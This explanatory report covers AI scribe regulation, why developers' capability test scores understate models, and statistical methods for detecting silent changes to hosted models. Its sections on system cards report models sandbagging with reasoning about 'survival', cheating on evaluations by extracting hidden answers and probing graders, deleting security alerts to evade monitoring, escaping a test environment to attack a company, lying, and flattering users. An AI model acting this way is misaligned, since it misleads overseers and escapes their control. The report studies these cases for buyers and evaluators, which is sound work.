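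In England, the classification of some scribes seems to have changed without any change to the software. NHS England, which runs the health service there, published its first guidance on these products, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, in April 2025. Sinclair McAusland explains in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that the guidance followed the MHRA's position at the time, under which a scribe was a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. NHS England also warned hospitals that year about scribes that did not comply with its requirements.

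In July 2026, the MHRA published the guidance behind the table above. Under this guidance, device law does not cover scribes that only summarise consultations for a clinician to review. A hospital that classified such a scribe as a device in 2025 may now have an outdated entry on its form, although the product hasn't changed. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed because the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

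The MHRA anticipated that scribes would gain functions, observing that flexible underlying technology lets manufacturers "rapidly deploy more complex uses". It told manufacturers to assess whether device rules apply each time they change their product. The manufacturer makes that assessment first, and if it considers the product administrative, no outside body necessarily checks its conclusion. NHS England's list of suppliers does not by itself provide this check, because the suppliers certify themselves.

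NHS England and the MHRA sent hospital executives a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), on the day the guidance came out. They asked boards to have a process for reviewing any new function that might change a scribe's regulatory status. They also advised hospitals to secure contractual rights to audit suppliers and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's AI model. A hospital that signed a contract without these rights will have to negotiate for them.

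The letter also tells hospitals to buy scribes that can connect to the electronic patient record, and it predicts that future products will create discharge summaries and order medicines or tests. The connection saves doctors from copying and pasting every note, but it also provides the access a scribe would need to act by itself. A hospital that connects a scribe to file notes should find out whether the scribe's account can also place orders. If it can, a later release might enable ordering just by adding a button, or let the scribe order without a doctor's approval just by removing one.

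The British government has also accepted recommendations that include pre-approved plans for changes to AI devices, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

### How far clinicians' review can be relied on

Vendors mainly argue that a clinician checks everything. One told The Medical Republic, in *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, that a scribe recommending a course of treatment "is not actually deciding an outcome for you; it's presenting you with options". Workday made a similar argument about its hiring software. The argument is stronger for scribes, because the doctor heard the conversation, examined the patient and is professionally responsible for the note.

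In Australia, a scribe that suggests a treatment is legally a medical device, whoever makes the final decision. Whether a doctor's review is an adequate safeguard in practice depends on how carefully doctors read the scribe's output. In its letter, NHS England asks boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little scrutiny. Both the letter and the TGA's guidance rely on clinicians to verify what goes into the record, but neither gives a figure for how often clinicians catch mistakes.

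Whether a doctor notices a scribe's mistake probably depends on the type of mistake. If the note wrongly says that the patient takes warfarin, the doctor may remember that the patient never said so. An omission is harder to spot because nothing on the page draws attention to it, particularly at the end of a day with 30 patients. Remembering the conversation is little help in checking a suggested diagnosis, because the suggestion goes beyond what anyone said. The doctor needs to know why the scribe made the suggestion, and the TGA found that scribes do not always make this clear. A good suggestion can help the patient. In the example, the scribe was right to raise diabetes, which the doctor had missed.

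A hospital can use staged consultations to measure how often doctors catch the scribe's mistakes. Actors play the patients, the testers plant one mistake in each draft note, and the doctors review the drafts as they normally would. Suppose they correct 34 of 40 planted mistakes, or 85%. If the hospital produces 10,000 notes a month and one in 20 contains a comparable mistake, the scribe makes 500 mistakes a month and about 75 of them reach patients' records. The real number could be higher, because doctors who know they are in a test would probably read more carefully than usual. For suggested diagnoses, the hospital could hide the suggestion until the doctor has decided, as with the recruiters' scores, then show it and check whether the decision improves.

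### What to ask after each release

The TGA advises clinicians to check regularly whether updates have added functions that change a product's intended purpose. A hospital can do this once for all its clinicians, ideally before a release reaches them. The person responsible for the scribe should be able to answer these questions:

- Does the new version write anything that nobody said? The hospital can keep a set of recorded test consultations, run them through the old and new versions, and look for added diagnoses, tests and treatments. It should press every new button as well, since some suggestions appear only on request.
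- Does the vendor describe every function, and do its descriptions agree? The instructions may call the product administrative while the sales presentation promises better diagnoses.
- If any function makes the scribe a device, is the product registered, certified or exempt as local law requires, and does that status cover the new function?
- Did the underlying model change, even if the feature list did not?
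- What can the scribe save, send or order without a click from the clinician? Someone should try this in a test copy of the record system and also check what the scribe's account has permission to do.
- Are new functions on by default, and can the hospital turn them off for everyone?
- Do clinicians still catch planted mistakes as often as they did before the release, even if the notes have improved?
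- Who can suspend the scribe, and how will clinicians write their notes that day?

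## AI developers' capability reports: why measured results can fall short of what a model can do

A hospital that tests its AI scribe is testing a finished product, which often runs on another company's language model. The model's developer usually runs its own tests before release and publishes a system card describing the tests, the results and the safeguards it put in place. When OpenAI revised its safety policy in 2025, it promised to keep publishing such findings with each release of a frontier model, meaning one of its most advanced.

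System cards are often the best public evidence of what a model can do, and most companies that build products on a model could not easily repeat the tests. But each score shows only what the model did under particular conditions. A reader who treats a score as the model's limit may underestimate the model, even if every score in the card is accurate.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have given it the right tools, instructions or time. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding which models need extra safeguards. It says testers should use the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available harness (the software that gives a model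 its tools, memory and instructions). Even then, OpenAI regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because harnesses and elicitation methods keep improving.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released on 5 February 2026, contains several examples of how test scores can understate what a model can do. In one biology test, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, and its score dipped. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

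Testers can also stop too early. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for software bugs, the model was still producing new results after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Irregular, a security firm that also tested the model, sometimes had to restart it because it asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to.

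Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. In OpenAI's Cyber Range test, a model attacks a simulated computer network and passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model that succeeds on only 20% of its tries would pass about 97% of the time. This lenient rule suits a threat assessment, since an attacker may be able to keep trying. The success rate on a single try is more useful to a company that wants a job done properly the first time.

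Differences in harnesses, the software around the models, can make comparisons between models unreliable. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of Irregular's network-attack challenges, while the older GPT-5.2-Thinking solved all of them. It would be odd for OpenAI's most capable model for cyber operations to be worse at attacking networks than its predecessor. Irregular ran the older model in its own harness and the newer one in OpenAI's, which may explain the difference.

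A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on science questions. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. In its framework, OpenAI tells testers to find a method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

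A test can also overstate how well a model would perform in real use. OpenAI's simulated networks have no defenders to interrupt an attack and less clutter than real networks. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage operations. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do in that test, and only rough evidence of what it would do in a company's own systems.

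### Two harnesses, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how many actions this takes. People can solve all of the games. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported two very different scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

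In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for the model. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that the model could keep using earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

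| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. Changing the effort setting moved the score by as much as 45 percentage points in the Standard harness but made little difference in the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a vendor would have little reason to prefer the lower-scoring setup.

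A buyer who saw only the 62.7% score could conclude that Astra is much better at these games than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. But the buyer might also assume that Astra is unreliable at learning unfamiliar tasks, and so underestimate a product with better memory. The 99.9% score shows that Astra can master the games when its harness preserves its reasoning, though not every product built on Astra will necessarily do as well.

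OpenAI gave the 99.9% on its launch page, and news reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had made this comparison itself, even though the figures came from different harnesses. Neither score predicts performance at work, because the games have fixed rules and goals, as ARC Prize points out.

For a form that records capability, the higher score is the better evidence. Zheng and colleagues' advice to rate the assembled system also applies, because a vendor could raise a product's capability considerably by improving its memory, without changing the model named on the form.

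### Whether cheating counts as success

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol when it tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon in June 2026. This horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

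METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade its work.

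The way METR scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards those four attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What a buyer could conclude from this figure alone |
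|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model can complete some tasks that would take a person more than a day, within the rules |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The horizon is probably above 13 hours, with no useful upper limit |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model can often obtain a passing score on very long tasks, by fair means or foul |

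Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Depending on which of these two figures they saw, a buyer might expect a useful assistant or a system that can take over a project.

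METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions because of that review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

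The right scoring rule depends on the buyer's question. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes only by exploiting its tests is useless. A company deciding what access to give the model has reason to look at the cheating itself, because a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment might do the same in the company's systems. METR's usual method gives the model no credit for that skill.

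The GPT-5.3-Codex card has a similar case. In a scenario about evading security monitoring, the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts it had set off, and reached its target. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the model then failed the scenario. The results table lists only "FAIL", so a buyer who skipped the text below it would miss this evidence of the model's skill.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

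OpenAI's framework uses measurements to classify models at two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this area at launch. It had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out.

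The framework requires safeguards "against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment" (extensive use inside OpenAI) of a model rated High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the complaint and OpenAI's response.

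OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Its framework defines this autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability. It conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

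The framework sets out these requirements in a table. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the column that describes the risk, but the next column, which lists the safeguards, has no such condition. The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better, though OpenAI's is possible, because the description of a risk can help explain when a safeguard is needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, also says that High cyber capability "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for large internal deployments.

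OpenAI's interpretation also depended on measuring long-range autonomy, but the company acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes, such as the TerminalBench benchmark. Its spokesperson added that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. OpenAI also wrote in the card that the model's performance in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked the ability, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

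None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But OpenAI assumed that the model lacked it when it couldn't measure it reliably, whereas it assumed that the model had High cyber capability when it couldn't rule that out. On OpenAI's own interpretation, the assumption about autonomy removed the need for the extra safeguards. OpenAI did monitor how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

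Developers have a commercial reason to resolve doubts about a model's capabilities in their own favour. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which was a party to the dispute with OpenAI, but Karnofsky was describing his own company.

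SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. If the Midas Project is right about the framework, OpenAI may have broken this law. According to Gallagher, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

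The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported no enforcement action over the February release. The founder of the Midas Project argued that the models in the attack clearly had long-range autonomy, because they had reportedly operated independently for days. This is a strong point about those models, but it is little evidence about the older GPT-5.3-Codex. The public still had no official ruling on whose reading of the framework was correct.

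### Classifying upward when in doubt

OpenAI was more cautious that August in assessing whether Astra had reached the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

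On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of internal tests. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it gave both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence on Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

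If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have had 25 fewer days to prepare. This matters particularly at the Critical level, where the framework requires safeguards during development and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. OpenAI released Astra two days after the final classification, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger and that OpenAI itself judged sufficient.

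Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards may flag customers' legitimate work as misuse and stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but a task sent through OpenAI's API will stop. A company that runs Astra overnight should plan for these interruptions.

Classifying a model at a higher level as a precaution also makes the label less precise. "High" can mean that a developer has demonstrated a capability or only that it cannot rule it out. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to hit High, while the system card said only that OpenAI was treating it as High. A deployer should therefore record the reason for a classification on its form along with the level.

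The practice works only if the developer asks the question in time, and even a cautious developer can argue for weeks about what it would have to rule out. Some safety experts told Nolan in July that the models in the Hugging Face attack appeared to be Critical already. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied this. The Midas Project's founder agreed with the experts but noted that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in that attack may not have been severe enough.

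### Which later versions developers test again

A system card describes a model at the time of its release. OpenAI's framework requires new tests for any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. It gives these examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent that substantially exceeds what earlier systems could do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
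- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

If it isn't clear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, decides.

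Several kinds of update can fall outside this list. A model that OpenAI already treats as High can improve a great deal without triggering a new assessment if the existing safeguards report covers the risk. Tesla's system can similarly improve while keeping its Level 2 label. The rule for incremental updates is also somewhat circular, since OpenAI may not discover an unexpected gain unless it tests for one. When OpenAI compresses or further trains a model it has judged to be below High, it ordinarily adds no safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

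Changes to a harness can also go untested. OpenAI might consider the memory features in the ARC-AGI-3 test a "significant new feature", but its framework doesn't define the term. If another company adds similar features to a product that runs on Astra, OpenAI has not changed its own deployment, so its framework may not require a test.

METR has used a more concrete standard for outside evaluations. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model, it relied partly on its previous analysis of GPT-5 because it had found no risk-critical changes to the model's "affordances, architectures or training incentives". Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, for instance through its tools. A reviewer can ask about these changes before running a benchmark. METR still measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, which was 2 hours and 42 minutes.

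Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had run further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the launch was safe.

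A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, because letting a model reason for longer can also raise its score. Either way, the gain looks like a "material increase in performance", and Google did not explain in its first answer why results for the old configuration were enough.

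A product's description can also put it outside a safety rule. xAI had set a 50% limit on how often a model could lie in a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, a week after publishing this policy it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Coding agents can often access files and run commands, so this exempted a model whose dishonesty could do considerable damage.

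SB 53 does little to standardise these triggers. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes a transparency report for each released model, but no standard for the tests behind it. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. A later Assembly analysis records that legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

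SB 53 mostly holds large developers to the retesting rules they write for themselves, which gives them a reason to write modest ones. Gallagher reports that the framework Anthropic published to comply with the law defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the company's separate, more detailed policy remains voluntary. A vague promise to retest after "significant" changes is hard to break, and outsiders have even more trouble checking it if the developer changes a hosted model without announcing a new version.

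## Hosted models that change under the same name

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. The customer's software sends a request to a named model and gets an answer, and the customer usually sees nothing else. The provider can therefore change what runs under that name while the customer's software keeps working. When GitHub turns on a new Copilot model by default, the new model has its own name. But a company whose approval form listed "GPT-4o" in 2025 could not tell from the name whether it was still using the model it had tested.

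### What can change behind a name

A provider can change a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, by training the model further or swapping it for another. It can also store the same weights less precisely, a technique called quantisation that saves memory and slightly alters the model's answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* why a provider might do either without telling customers. Smaller and quantised models cost less to run, and a busy provider may send requests to whichever model has spare capacity.

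Other changes don't alter the model's weights. Providers often add system instructions, which the model reads before the user's text. In three incidents in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X got a version with altered instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

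Requests also pass through routers, which choose the machine that handles them, and through safety filters, which can block a request or an answer. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet nobody detected them for weeks, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

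OpenAI's *Changelog* for 2026 includes some harmless updates to models that kept their names. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by improving the software that runs it, and said the weights had not changed. In March, it fixed a bug in the component that reads images for GPT-5.4, and said some customers might see better results.

### Fixed versions and moving names

Some names always refer to the same model, while others refer to whichever model is newest. It is hard to tell which kind a name is by looking at it.

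| Name in the API | What it refers to | Does the provider replace the model behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | One dated version | No |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest dated version of Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, if Anthropic releases another |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One fixed version | No |
| gemini-3.5-flash | One stable model | "Usually" not |
| gemini-flash-latest | The newest Flash release, which may be experimental | Yes, after two weeks' notice by email |
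| chat-latest | The newest ChatGPT model for Plus and Pro subscribers | Yes, regularly |

The short name for Claude Sonnet 4.5 can be switched to a different version of the model, but the one for 4.6 cannot, because Anthropic changed its naming system between the two. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the newer names can also be switched. Google recommends a specific stable model for most finished products, and OpenAI likewise advises against using chat-latest in them. OpenAI's changelog records new versions of chat-latest on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. In June the name referred to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but by August it referred to the newest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers.

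OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, also offers model names that switch to new releases. In *Latest resolution*, OpenRouter advertises that customers can "pick up new releases without redeploying". This is convenient for a prototype, but it removes the step where a company would normally review the new model.

A hosted model's behaviour can change under the same name. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but says its router, safety filters and sampling logic (the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities) can change and occasionally alter the results. Vendors also eventually retire fixed versions, and the customer then has to choose a replacement, which is a natural time for a review.

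When a hospital buys an AI scribe, the scribe's vendor chooses the model name. The hospital can ask the vendor whether it uses a fixed version and whether it will give notice before switching to another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year, all under the same name. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

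The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, so training favoured answers they liked. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Neither result should have been very reassuring, because none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's user trials rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, on which a flattering model is likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision.

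VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user reports of the updated GPT-4o supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that the update had a problem. It changed the system instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again.

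OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. The update gave the model no new permissions, so an approval form that listed every permission would have stayed accurate.

Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models, along with known limitations. These measures should catch another flattering model, but OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything. Customers also can't rely on every notice to explain a change. OpenAI's August 2026 entry for chat-latest announced a new version and linked to a page about it, but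 did not itself describe how the model's behaviour had changed.

### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

Customers can look for changes themselves by comparing a model's answers over time. They can't just check whether the text is identical, because models choose words partly at random and the same model will answer the same question in different ways. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this problem. It works as follows:

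1. Choose a fixed set of prompts, ideally from the customer's own work. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect reference answers, about ten per prompt. If the developer has published the model's weights, these can come from a trusted copy. Otherwise they have to come from the service itself at an earlier date, such as the day the company approved it.
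3. Send the same prompts to the service with the same settings, and collect the same number of answers.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets.
5. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares how similar the answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

**MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]**

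P is the reference and Q is the service. For a given prompt, p and p′ are two reference answers, and q and q′ are two of the service's answers. E is an average over many such pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a k that counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose two reference answers match at 10% of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 11%, and a reference answer matches one from the service at 9%. The MMD is then 0.10 + 0.11 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.03. If the model had not changed, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

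A permutation test checks whether the 0.03 could be chance. The tester repeatedly mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD. If only four of 1,000 shuffles give 0.03 or more, the result would be very unusual for an unchanged model. The tester sets a threshold in advance, often 5%, which is also how often the test will wrongly flag an unchanged model.

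### How well the test works

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% threshold, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% across versions of five models that had been quantised or watermarked (given a hidden pattern in their output that lets a provider recognise its own text). Power was much lower for the mildest form of quantisation. The test caught nearly every swap between different models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

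Cai and colleagues got worse results with a very similar set-up. The test's power stayed below 20% for quantised versions of smaller models. A test with a median of 77.4% can therefore still miss most changes of some kinds, so a customer who cares about a particular change should first try the test on an example of it.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular Llama model at a particular provider, for less than $1 each. Meta publishes the weights of Llama models, and 11 of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. At the 1% significance threshold they used, fewer than one such difference would be expected by chance in 31 tests.

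Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. But a failed test doesn't mean a model has become worse. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

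### Monitoring a model every hour

A customer who tests once a year could miss a change for months, but sampling hundreds of answers every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced the cost by using the probabilities a model computes when choosing a single token. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it chooses one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities.

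The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records these log probabilities. They vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method averages them over several requests. It then calculates how far the averages have moved and uses shuffling, as above, to test whether the change is larger than chance would explain.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later developed a method that needs only the token itself. At a "temperature" of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, the first token varies between requests. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Prompts that produce these ties are called border inputs. To find them, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those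 that produce more than one answer.

The table compares the methods on models that the researchers deliberately altered. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What the API must return | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
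| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | One token | 0.9 | $2.20 |

All four costs use GPT-4.1's prices. The border-input result comes from a later experiment with more models, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable. The researchers who devised the two cheapest methods also built the benchmark, which includes changes as small as one extra training step. Model equality testing does better on the larger changes that Gao and colleagues studied. Those changes probably matter more to most customers.

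Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. With a 5% threshold, hourly tests of an unchanged model would produce about 438 false alarms a year (5% of 8,760 tests). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months, and still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in almost seven years of combined observation.

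These changes are only suspected because the researchers could not confirm them. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

The border-input method has produced one confirmed case. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used it to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog, stating that on 29 January it had redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who had recorded the old name would have been using a model with about twice as many parameters.

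Neither cheap method works on every endpoint. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and the search for border inputs succeeded on 78% of 131 endpoints. Providers can also make monitoring harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out requests for a single token there.

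### When the provider wants to hide the change

Resellers of access to expensive models have a particular reason to substitute cheaper ones. Asking the model what it is won't reliably reveal a substitution. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer but gave reliable details of their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A single system instruction could often make one model identify itself as another.

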